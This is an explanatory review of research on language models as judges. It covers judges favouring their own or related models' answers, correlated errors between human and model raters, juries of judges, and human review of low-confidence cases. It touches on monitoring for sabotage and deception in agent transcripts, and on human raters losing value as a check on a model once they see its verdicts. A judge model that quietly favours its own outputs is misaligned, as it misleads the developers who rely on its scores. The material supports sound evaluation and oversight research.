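Researchers can't look up the correct answer to an open-ended question, so some use outside models to measure the quality of responses. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used three such models and found that a judge's response style and later training both affect how strongly it prefers its own responses.

Yang and colleagues used outside scores to find pairs of answers about equal in quality. They then compared how often a judge chose its own answer in both orders with how often it chose a designated answer when other models had written both answers. A judge with no bias for or against its own answers should have the same rate in both cases. The table shows six of the 20 judges.

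| Judge | Chose its own answer | Chose the designated answer of another model | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 49.9% | 39.9% | +10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight of the 20 models favoured themselves, nine favoured other models, and three were close to neutral. A judge that was good at telling a clearly better answer from a worse one could still have either bias. LongCat scored highest on the test of this ability and also favoured itself most strongly.

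These differences depend on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro being right about which answers are equally good. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.66, and on deliberately difficult cases, their classification of pairs as equal or unequal matched three human experts' 79.8% of the time. If GPT-5 and Gemini overrate Claude's style, many of Claude's answers in these "equal" pairs are actually weaker, and Claude is right to reject them. The study's breakdown by task type is hard to reconcile with its totals, so the breakdown isn't good evidence of where the bias is strongest.

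#### Self-preference on a checklist

Pombal and colleagues found that rubrics of yes-or-no criteria reduce self-preference compared with pairwise comparison but don't remove it. They looked at criteria that an answer fails and measured how often a judge wrongly marks them as met. They then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models.

On the programming tests, this ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5's ratio exaggerates the problem because it judged 97% of the tests correctly overall, so a few errors on its own code can produce a very large ratio. The code that GPT-5 gets wrong also probably comes from harder problems, where it may misjudge solutions by any author. On the simple instructions, nearly all of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it.

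Self-preference had a smaller but still important effect on HealthBench, a realistic test that grades medical conversations against criteria that people, including doctors, might interpret differently. Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's verdicts with the majority verdict of five models and found that self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points, which could change its place in a ranking of leading models.

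Judges favoured themselves more on criteria that describe a fault than on criteria that describe a merit, which is unfortunate because fault criteria are there to catch failures. They also favoured themselves more on communication and on when to refer someone to emergency care than on accuracy. Since the reference verdicts came from other models, the study would miss any failure that most of the five models overlooked.

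#### What reduces it

Asking the judge to reason before it decides has given mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning made judges less likely to defend their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues used a stricter control and found that reasoning helped some models but tended to increase the bias in Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues found no benefit from more reasoning on the simple instructions.

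Yang and colleagues had more success with a change to the prompt. They asked the judge to pick the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority of the five choices. Across four models that strongly preferred their own answers, this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the other three must have improved much less.

Dividing the judgment into smaller parts doesn't always help, though. Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when a judge received one criterion at a time instead of the whole checklist. Separate calls for each criterion, as in *SIGMA*, may therefore slightly increase this bias. A jury of models from five companies reduced the bias on the simple instructions and was at least as accurate as its members, but some bias remained.

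### Preferring a relative's answers

Developers often train a small model on answers written by a large one. If the large model or a related model then judges the small one, it may favor habits the small model learned from those answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Preference Leakage* and described three ways the large model and the judge can be related. They may be the same model, one may be derived from the other, or both may belong to the same family, such as GPT.

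To measure it, they had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each write answers to the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of a small model on each set, so that each copy had a different teacher. The teachers then judged contests between the copies. If a student wins a share x of contests according to its own teacher and a share y according to the other student's teacher, its leakage score is

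(x − y) / (x + y)

The researchers averaged this over the two students in each contest. The table gives results for two kinds of student, averaged over two sets of questions.

| Student model | GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers | Llama and Gemini as teachers | GPT-4o and Llama as teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 16.4% | −0.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 27.9% | 21.9% | 1.7% |

If a student's win rates from the two judges average 50%, a score of 27.9% means that its win rate is 64% when its teacher judges and 36% when the other model does. A gap that large could easily determine which of two models a developer thinks is better. The bias was strongest for the smallest students, perhaps because they learn their teacher's format and phrasing more readily than its abilities. It also increased with the share of the training data that came from the teacher.

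All the high scores involve Gemini, while GPT-4o and Llama show almost no leakage towards their own students. These two judges may be fairer to each other's students, or they may have the same preferences. If both reward the same empty phrases, x and y rise together and the score stays at zero. The measure detects only preferences that differ between judges, so a low score isn't evidence that either judge is right.

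Preference leakage is harder to prevent than direct self-preference. The judge has trouble recognising answers from models trained on its outputs, so hiding model names won't help. Companies also seldom disclose whose answers they trained a model on, so a developer who picks a judge from another company may still choose one whose answers were used to train her model.

A judge related to the model it grades doesn't always show a measurable bias. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on examples written by Claude Sonnet 5 to coach dental hygiene students. None of the five judges they tried met their criterion for favouring its own family or the source of the training data. But the test used only 200 practice scenarios, and no dental expert has graded the answers.

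The same study shows how hard it is to interpret one judge's disagreement with the rest. One of the commercial judges reported hallucinations that none of the other judges did. The researchers treated this as a problem with that judge, but without a fact check, it may have been the only one that detected real hallucinations.

### Failures that experts see

Experts can also catch failures that a general-purpose judge doesn't look for. Huang and colleagues saw this with flattery, and Raina and colleagues with the practical problems of checking a prisoner's mail. The clearest case in research is *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which compared literature reviews, or summaries of what researchers know about a topic and what remains to be studied.

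In one study, 105 people who had written papers on AI received topics in their own areas. Each compared two anonymous drafts on coverage of the literature, support for claims, structure, suggestions for research and overall usefulness. The experts ranked human drafts first on all five. They picked a winner on overall usefulness in 904 comparisons between a human and an AI draft, and chose the AI draft in 208 of them (23%). On support for claims, the best system, GPT-5.2, was only slightly behind people. The gap was much wider on structure and suggestions for research.

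Ordinary model judges' rankings of the drafts had a correlation of only about 0.47 with the experts' rankings, and the judges did worst on structure and research suggestions. A draft can divide a field into sections without explaining how the approaches relate, or end with proposals that would suit almost any topic. The researchers had warned the experts not to be misled by fluent writing, long lists of references or generic remarks about future work.

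The correlation alone doesn't show which drafts the judges misplaced. If it covers all ten entries in the main ranking, a judge that ordered the nine AI systems exactly as the experts did, but put human drafts last instead of first, would score 0.45. Many small disagreements could produce the same number. The difference matters because a judge that misplaced only the human drafts could still identify the best AI system, but couldn't measure how far that system was from good work.

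Zhao and colleagues corrected much of this by giving a judge research gaps that people had identified and examples of expert verdicts on similar topics. Its correlation with the experts' ranking on overall usefulness rose to 0.79, which is comparable to the consistency among the experts. The judge could evidently apply much of the experts' standard after seeing examples, but people first had to supply about 3,000 judgments, and the judge will also repeat the experts' oversights.

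## How far the errors of people and judges overlap

A second rater helps only with failures that the first one misses. The experts who compared literature reviews saw weaknesses that model judges overlooked, and a model judge with accurate factual recall may detect an invented clinical trial that a hurried crowd worker accepts. The number of failures that both raters miss depends on how often each one misses a failure and whether they miss the same failures.

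### Calculating the overlap

Suppose people miss a share m of flawed outputs and a judge misses a share n. If their misses are independent, both miss a share mn. In practice some flaws are hard for everyone, so the overlap is usually larger. The error correlation φ measures how much larger:

share that both miss = mn + φ√(m(1 − m)n(1 − n))

This is the ordinary definition of correlation, rearranged for raters who either catch a flaw or miss it. The square root is the product of their standard deviations.

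If people miss 30% of 1,000 flawed outputs and the judge misses 20%, the first term is 0.06 and the square root is about 0.183.

| Error correlation | Missed by both | Missed only by the judge | Missed only by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 140 | 240 |
| 0.3 | 115 | 85 | 185 |
| 0.7 | 188 | 12 | 112 |

Each rater's miss rate is the same in every row. But people catch only 12 of the judge's 200 misses when the correlation between their errors is 0.7, compared with 140 when the errors are independent. The correlation can't go above 0.76 with these miss rates, because at that point people miss everything the judge misses.

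The judge's errors can correlate highly with people's even if it didn't learn from them. Suppose 200 of the flaws are invented references, of which people miss 90% and the judge 80%. The other 800 are visible to a careful reader, and people miss 15% of them and the judge 5%. The overall miss rates are still 30% and 20%. If the misses are independent within each group, people and the judge both miss the same 144 references and 6 other flaws, or 150 in total. The correlation is then 0.49, entirely because invented references are hard for both to catch. The correlation therefore depends on the mix of flaws as well as on the raters, so a figure from one set of outputs may not hold for another.

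### Why agreement rates can't supply the correlation

An overall agreement rate doesn't show how many flawed outputs people and the judge both miss, because it also counts their agreement on sound outputs. Suppose the 1,000 flawed outputs are part of a batch of 10,000, and that people and the judge agree on 95% of the 9,000 sound ones. At an error correlation of 0.7, they both catch 688 of the flawed outputs and both miss 188, so their overall agreement is 94.3%. If their errors on the flawed outputs were independent, they would both miss only 60, but the overall rate would still be 94.3% if they agreed on 97.9% of the sound outputs. Telling the two cases apart requires reference labels that show which outputs are flawed.

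Two raters with equal error rates may make all the same errors or entirely different ones, so error rates alone don't show how far the errors of people and judges overlap. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had models mark the exact words in a text that contained a mistake or a propaganda technique. The models made errors at about the same rate as skilled crowd workers, but they agreed only moderately with human annotators.

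To measure the overlap, researchers therefore have to compare the raters item by item. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compared people with image-recognition networks, uses the term error consistency for how far two raters are right and wrong on the same items beyond what chance would produce. When both raters are usually right, most of the information comes from their few errors. Two of the studies below, one on photographs and one on text, report a similar measure, the correlation between two raters' correctness across all items. Both studies also count rejecting something sound as an error, so their correlations are not quite the same measure as the φ in the example, which covers only missed flaws.

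### Fake photographs of damage

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) compared people and models directly, though at detecting synthetic images, a task quite different from giving preference feedback. They collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in consumer disputes, such as spoiled food, dented cars and receipts, and had six image generators each produce a synthetic counterpart to every photograph. Then 136 people without forensic training judged 20 images each, and GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL judged all 1,400.

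On the 999 images that both people and models judged, the correlation between people's correctness and a model's was 0.26 to 0.34, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between two models. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the synthetic images. If their errors had been independent, they would all have missed about 10%. Using models from three companies evidently did little to reduce shared errors.

One synthetic image showed burnt toast served with freshly diced tomatoes. All four models classified it as real with high confidence, and GPT-5.1's explanation cited the natural lighting and textures. One participant said it was fake because nobody would put burnt food on a plate with good tomatoes. Participants' explanations often drew on everyday experience like this, but the models' explanations almost never did.

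A shared tendency to call images real also raised the correlation between the models. They never called a real photograph fake, and they accepted most synthetic images unless the signs were obvious. People made mistakes in both directions and called 35.8% of the real photographs fake. Their independence from the models is less valuable than it looks, because random guesses would also be independent. A coin toss would catch half of the fakes that every model missed, but it would also reject half of the real photographs. People called 48.5% of the images from the hardest generator fake, while the models caught 5.9%. People did see something that the models didn't, but much of their apparent advantage was luck, since their rate on these images was only 13 points higher than on real photographs.

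Each image also had only two or three human verdicts on average, so chance differences between participants make the measure of people's correctness noisier and lower its correlation with the models' correctness. Tan and colleagues don't report how strongly one group of people would correlate with another, so it isn't clear how much of the gap between 0.3 and 0.7 this noise explains.

Although the correlation was low, the majority of people and the majority of models were both wrong on 15.2% of images. Only the human majority was wrong on another 10.4%, and only the model majority on 18.8%. Ignoring ties, the human majority was wrong on 25.6% of images and the model majority on 34.0%. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on only 8.7%. Putting these shares into the formula gives a correlation of 0.31, in line with the published range.

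### Measurements on text

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant measurement on text. The researchers assembled 3,957 questions with reference answers from eight datasets. The tasks included checking facts, telling whether a model was lying and deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. At least three crowd workers answered each question, and the researchers used their most common answer.

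People were right on 62.5% of the questions and Anthropic's Sonnet on 65.3%. Only people were right on 12.7% and only Sonnet on 15.5%, which leaves 22%, or about 870 questions, on which both were wrong. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about 515. The researchers report an error correlation of 0.41 between people and a model and 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. As with the photographs, the models' errors correlated more with each other than with people's, but the gap was much narrower.

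Shi and colleagues chose datasets on which both people and models often make mistakes, so the results describe hard questions, not typical chatbot answers. They also accepted datasets in which up to 10% of the reference answers might be wrong. When both raters are right but the reference answer is wrong, this counts as a shared error, so part of the 22% may be an artefact. Each question also had a correct answer, whereas a preference rater may weigh an error against an answer's other merits.

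#### Less accurate people

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, shows why other numbers matter besides the correlation. It compared crowd workers with GPT-5-mini on questions about science, long documents, facts and deception. The model was right 68.9% of the time, and the workers' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The workers were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions.

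If these figures all describe the same questions, people and the model were both wrong on about 22% of them, compared with the 16% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors is then about 0.29, lower than in the study by Shi and colleagues. Yet people corrected a smaller share of the model's errors, 29% compared with 37%, because they were wrong half the time. Experts might well have done better on the science questions, some of which were at graduate level or beyond.

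Xu and colleagues also examined where people's errors differed from the model's. In one set of conversations with a hidden agenda, people noticed attempts at manipulation, while the model detected technical threats. In transcripts of software agents that might be sabotaging their task, people noticed warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, and the model detected sabotage buried in routine operations. People contributed most when the clue was that someone was behaving oddly.

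*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) found that combining fact-checks from people and a model, based on the model's confidence, was more accurate than using either alone. This would be impossible if people and the model made all the same errors. However, the three studies of text aren't independent confirmations, because Rishub Jain led or co-led all of them.

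*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), however, reports that people and language models gave closely matching answers, including wrong ones, to questions about everyday situations. In one item, the correct completion was that the soup gets colder, but neither people nor models tended to give it. The researchers asked people some of the same questions again after they had answered wrongly, and accuracy on the two occasions correlated at 0.60, so inattention doesn't explain all of the mistakes. They also considered whether some participants had used a language model to answer, which would make people and models look more alike than they are. This is a concern for any study that recruits raters online.

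The overlap varies by task. A model trained on human writing may easily pick up a habit of thought that runs throughout that writing, but it is less likely to share the errors a crowd worker makes when tired halfway through a long transcript.

### When people see the model's answer

The correlation of 0.41 applies to people who worked alone. In a second part of their study, Shi and colleagues showed people up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale. People's overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% to 61.7%. Their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when answering by itself, and rose by 7.3 points on the questions Sonnet got right.

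These figures imply that the share of questions on which both were wrong rose from 22% (roughly 870 questions) to about 28% (roughly 1,090), and the error correlation rose from about 0.39 to about 0.62. By this measure, a person who had seen Sonnet's suggestions resembled Sonnet about as closely as Gemini did. Seeing a correct alternative didn't help much. In the lie-detection dataset, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another was right, only 11% of the responses that used a listed candidate picked the right one.

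The same thing happened when Gemini split each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose by two points, but accuracy on Gemini's errors fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Shi and colleagues caution that comparing the conditions doesn't prove that the assistance caused the change. But deference would naturally produce such a change, and some of Zheng and colleagues' raters were willing to change their votes after reading GPT-4's explanation.

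A developer who shows raters a model's verdict to speed them up may lose most of their value as a check on the model. Measuring accuracy alone wouldn't reveal the loss, because more correct answers on easy questions offset it. However, Jain and colleagues found that people relied too much on the model when they saw its label, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence.

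### Judges that repeat each other's errors

The studies so far suggest that models resemble one another more than they resemble people. Research on judges suggests the same, even when the judges work quite differently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. One of them, Jev, costs a small fraction of what an ordinary judge does.

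The researchers took the 12 errors Jev was most confident about from each of seven datasets in which people had rated essays, dialogue or other answers on a scale. Three ordinary judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, gave 252 verdicts on these 84 cases, and 242 of them (96.0%) repeated Jev's answer. If the errors were independent, the expected figure would be 50.3%. This baseline is based on how often each judge gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label, so it already accounts for a general tendency to mark harshly. More expensive judges from the same companies still repeated 94.8% of the errors. When the researchers used a second decision model, built by another company, the ordinary judges repeated 86.5% of its errors, against an expected 47.9%.

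In this study, an "error" is any verdict that differs from the human label. On the six datasets with several raters per item, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items where the human raters disagreed with each other, so many of them may be reasonable verdicts rather than mistakes. The human raters may also have followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out. The 96.0% is good evidence that different judges give the same answers, but weaker evidence that those answers are wrong.

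Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CulturalRiddles*, found shared errors among judges that seemed as good as people. Native speakers wrote riddles for 62 communities. One German riddle asks for the name of the German 9/11. The answer is *Schicksalstag*, or "day of fate", because Germans write the day before the month and several turning points in their history fell on 9 November. Two judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, marked other models' answers to the riddles. They agreed with native speakers on whether an answer was correct (kappa 0.79 to 0.81) about as closely as two native speakers agreed with each other (0.80).

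The two judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. Each rejected 25% to 29% of the answers that a native speaker had accepted as valid alternatives to the reference answer, compared with about 5% of answers labelled simply as correct. They also accepted too many wrong answers from the strongest models. Both judges accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that native speakers had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. A capable model's wrong answer is presumably more plausible, and a judge without knowledge of the culture can't detect the error.

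Some of the shared errors must be mistakes in the human labels. If a native speaker marks a good answer wrong and both judges accept it, the judges are counted as making the same error. Two native speakers disagreed often enough for this to matter. People and judges also found some of the same answers difficult. Where the judges disagreed with each other, two native speakers disagreed on 27% of answers, more than eight times the rate where the judges agreed.

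Neither of these studies can reveal a blind spot that judges share with people, because both treat people's verdicts as correct.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using questions with known answers. Across more than 350 models, larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. When Kim and colleagues used the best model from each company as a judge, it tended to overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. This happens because a judge that mistakes a wrong answer for the right one gives credit to every model that chose it. Rao and Callison-Burch report that Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

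Part of this trend may come from the tests. As models improve, the questions they still get wrong are increasingly the hardest ones and those with faulty reference answers, and all good models will be marked wrong on the latter. There is still a practical risk that a better judge makes fewer errors but shares more of them with the model it judges. Adding judges then helps less than one would expect from their number, which fits Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that combined judges converge on a standard of their own.

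### A person or another judge

In the cases researchers have measured, a model judge resembles another judge more than it resembles a person. Whether a person is therefore a better partner for a judge depends on the person's accuracy. Suppose the first judge misses 20% of 1,000 flawed outputs, and a developer can add either a person or a second judge that also misses 20%. The table assumes that rough correlations from the two studies that measured both kinds of pair also hold for missed flaws.

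| Second rater | Misses on its own | Correlation with the first judge | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, as in the photograph study | 30% | 0.30 | 115 |
| Judge, as in the photograph study | 20% | 0.70 | 152 |
| Person, as in the text study | 30% | 0.41 | 135 |
| Judge, as in the text study | 20% | 0.60 | 136 |
| Less accurate person, as in the text study | 50% | 0.41 | 182 |

With the correlations from photographs, the person is the better partner, despite missing 50% more flaws than the second judge. With the correlations from text, the two are equally good. If the person misses half of all flaws, the second judge is clearly better. So a judge may complement a person better than it complements another judge, but only if the person is reasonably good at the task, hasn't seen the judge's verdict, and doesn't reject too many sound outputs. The table doesn't include sound outputs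 that are wrongly rejected.

The person's advantage may also shrink when a reward model is trained on many human verdicts. Random mistakes account for part of the low correlation, and training averages most of them out. The systematic errors that remain may match a judge's more often. As a rough illustration, if the answers of two separate groups of people correlated at 0.6 and the language model's answers hardly varied, removing the noise from people's answers would raise the text study's correlation from 0.41 to about 0.53.

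These figures are all averages over many kinds of question, and no study here measures the correlation for preference verdicts on answers with known flaws. The correlation would make little difference for flaws that hardly anyone catches. If people miss 95% of invented references and a judge without a search tool misses 80%, then out of every 1,000, people catch 50 and the judge catches 200. Both miss 750 if they catch entirely different references, and 800 if the judge catches every one that people do.

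## What replacing or adding raters does to the undetected failures

In the earlier example of 1,000 flawed outputs, people miss 300 and the judge misses 200, with an error correlation of 0.3. Both miss 115, the judge alone misses 85, and people alone miss 185. How many go undetected depends on whose verdict counts when the two disagree.

Catching more flaws usually means rejecting more sound outputs too. To account for this, suppose the batch also contains 9,000 sound outputs, that each rater wrongly rejects 5% of them, and that these errors also have a correlation of 0.3.

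| Rule | Flawed outputs missed | Of these, caught by people working alone | Sound outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide | 300 | 0 | 450 |
| The judge decides | 200 | 85 | 450 |
| A flag from either is enough | 115 | 0 | 749 |
| Both must flag | 385 | 85 | 151 |

Replacing people with the judge reduces undetected failures by a third, but also changes which ones go undetected. Testing the judge only on the 300 failures that people missed would overstate the reduction as 62%, because it would leave out the 85 that people caught and the judge misses. If those 85 include omissions like the missing works council consultation, they could do more harm than the 185 that the judge now catches.

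Accepting a flag from either rater leaves only the 115 failures that both miss, and adds no new ones. No rule that relies on these two verdicts alone can leave fewer. But this rule also rejects 749 sound outputs, and only 54% of its flags are correct, compared with 61% when people decide alone. That may be worthwhile if someone investigates each flag. If a flag simply lowers an answer's score, the policy being trained is penalised for many good answers.

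Requiring both raters to flag an output leaves more failures undetected, because any failure that only one rater catches goes unflagged. A developer might still choose this rule because it produces few false alarms, for example when deciding which answers to delete from a dataset.

With preference pairs, another option is to discard those on which raters disagree. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, describe keeping only examples with enough agreement as a common strategy. Suppose each of the 1,000 flawed outputs is paired with a better answer, and missing the flaw means preferring the worse one. Discarding disagreements leaves 615 correct verdicts and 115 wrong ones, so the error rate falls from 30% with people alone to about 16%, but both raters made every error that remains. The 270 discarded pairs are the ones where one rater caught a flaw that the other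 missed.

### Averaging and voting

With more than two raters, developers usually average the scores or take a majority vote. Both methods work well against random errors, but they can also cancel out a correct objection.

For example, a person who has looked up the invented clinical trial might give the medical answer that cites it 2 out of 10, and a more cautious answer that cites nothing 7. A judge without a search tool might give them 9 and 7. If the developer averages the two raters' scores, the answer with the invented trial gets 5.5 and loses. With two such judges it gets 6.7 and still loses, but with three it gets 7.25 and wins. Under majority voting, two judges are enough to outvote the person, because her vote counts the same however serious her objection is.

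Human raters can be outvoted even when they all notice a flaw. Suppose three people each miss a certain kind of flaw 30% of the time, independently, so their majority misses it about 22% of the time. A developer then adds four copies of a judge that misses the flaw 80% of the time, and the copies always vote alike. The copies hold four of the seven votes, so the panel also misses the flaw 80% of the time, however the people vote. Counting the copies as one vote would prevent this. If two of the three people caught the flaw, the worst result would be a tie, which the developer could have someone check.

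Mixing human and model labels in one training set has a similar effect, because a reward model learns to predict the share of labels that favor each answer. If people catch a flaw 70% of the time and the judge catches it 20% of the time, people must supply more than 60% of the labels for most labels to favor the better answer. If they supply 10%, only 25% of the labels favor the better answer, and the reward model learns to score the flawed one higher.

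Some juries also need protection from a judge that malfunctions. *RoPoLL* (2026) describes one judge whose badly formatted reply is recorded by the software as a row of zeros, and another that rates everything near the maximum. It proposes replacing the ordinary average with a robust one that extreme scores affect less. That makes sense when the extreme score comes from a software error, but in the medical example it comes from the only rater who looked up the trial. The median, the simplest robust average, of 2, 9 and 9 is 9, so that rater's low score would not lower the result.

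### How many independent votes a jury contains

A jury combines the verdicts of several model judges, on the reasoning that models from different companies should make different mistakes. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) tested a jury of three relatively small models: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The jury and GPT-4, acting as a single judge, each compared answers to factual questions with reference answers.

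On three datasets, the jury's kappa with human annotators was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, while GPT-4's was 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83. The jury also cost seven to eight times less. But its best member did nearly as well alone on the first two datasets and slightly better on the third. GPT-4's low kappa on the first dataset was partly due to its prompt, since telling it not to overthink raised it to 0.73.

The jury was more useful against self-preference. On one set of questions, the most inflated accuracy score for each judge model came from that model itself, and pooling the verdicts reduced this bias. Verga and colleagues treated the human verdicts as correct, so their results show that a jury can offset its members' individual biases, but can't show whether it catches errors that people miss.

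#### The effective number of votes

Later researchers measured how much independent information a jury provides. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of votes is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same random variation. It equals n when ρ = 0 and 1 when ρ = 1. As n grows, it approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.39 even a thousand judges provide fewer than 2.6 effective votes.

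Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used this formula on nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hossain and colleagues applied it to several other juries. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses a jury to check labels for products sold online, reports the result for 21 combinations of model and prompt.

| Jury | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
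|---|---|---|
| Nine models on sentence pairs (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| The same nine on preference pairs (Kohli) | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Five small open models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

A jury of copies of one model is worse still. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), increasing the jury from one copy of a very small model to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the copies' errors had a correlation of about 0.95.

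Using models from different companies doesn't reliably prevent shared errors. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so mixing families helped. But Kohli found a difference of only about 0.05 on sentence pairs, and the three most similar pairs of judges all came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

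#### Few votes can still be good votes

A jury with more effective votes is not necessarily more accurate. The three leading models in the table provide 1.4 effective votes, and their majority was right on 93.3% of the preference pairs in a sample from RewardBench. A mixed jury of six leading models and five small ones provided 3.8 effective votes but was right on 91.5%. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed jury did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. Weaker judges add new errors as well as new information, so a developer needs to check whether adding them helps on her own task.

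In Kohli's tests, the jury about matched its best judge on MNLI, where it was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs and the best judge on 71.8%. On the other three datasets, the best judge beat the jury by between 2.5 and 6.5 points. A developer can't always use the best judge alone, because she needs reference labels to know which one it is. *SynthAVE* reports that its jury beat every individual judge, so juries can be worth having even with few effective votes.

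Kohli also tried combining the verdicts by giving more accurate judges more weight, and by estimating each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the jury's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. If all the judges miss an invented reference, changing their weights won't reveal it.

The greatest danger is probably overconfidence. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 MNLI pairs, and 29 of those verdicts (9.1%) differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. Independent judges would have been unanimously wrong on only about 0.02%. Kohli deliberately included many disputed items, so some of the 29 may be ambiguous pairs where the human majority isn't clearly right, but a developer would still be mistaken to treat nine matching verdicts as near-certain.

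Counting every judge's vote as separate evidence can also mislead a developer comparing two systems. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 preference pairs and tested whether ten judges favoured one side. In up to 28% of the draws, the difference was statistically significant when each vote counted as a separate observation, but not when each pair did.

#### Judges that vote as a bloc

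An average correlation can also hide a small group of judges that fail together. Hossain and colleagues examined 319 RewardBench pairs where the majority of ten judges was wrong, and found that removing one group with correlated errors made the majority right on 104 of them. On those 104 pairs, the group had helped outvote judges that were correct. Because the analysis covers only pairs the jury got wrong, it doesn't show whether removing the group would improve the jury overall.

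In a more artificial test, the researchers reversed the reference labels on pairs where judges with a strong position bias supported the answer marked as worse. The majority vote became less reliable, yet the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the implied number of effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0. A developer looking only at the number of effective votes would have thought the jury had become more independent.

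All these juries consisted of models. Kohli estimated that ten people labelling the same sentence pairs would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models. This comparison favours people because it counts any departure from the human majority as an error. Kohli leaves open whether a mixed panel of people and models would do better than either group alone. If it did, giving each of nine models the same weight as each of three people would still be a poor way to combine their votes.

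### Sending doubtful cases to people

A developer can use the judge's ratings for most cases and send only those where its confidence is low to people, instead of having every rater vote on every case. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The task was to decide whether each sentence was factually accurate, with carefully checked human labels as the reference.

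The AI rater split a sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict as its answer. Its confidence was the share of runs that gave that verdict. The human raters came from Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, and could also search the web. They weren't chosen for fact-checking skill.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of several verdicts was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people did better, at 71.3% to the AI's 60.5%. Sending those 280 to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

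Jain and colleagues then gave people an assistant that showed the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict. With this help, the majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. The table shows approximate error counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Who decides | Overall accuracy | Errors on the 280 doubtful sentences | Errors on the other 1,638 |
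|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 111 | 125 |
| Majority of people | 80.6% | 80 | 292 |
| AI, with doubtful sentences sent to people | 89.3% | 80 | 125 |
| The same, with evidence shown to people | 91.3% | 43 | 125 |

These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers picked the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy. They also let people from earlier rounds take the final test with evidence, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

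#### What to show the human raters

The researchers compared nine forms of assistance in separate experiments, with about 70 people in each. On doubtful sentences where the AI was right, unassisted people were right 71.3% of the time. This rose to 79.3% when people saw search results and evidence, and to 84% when they also saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence.

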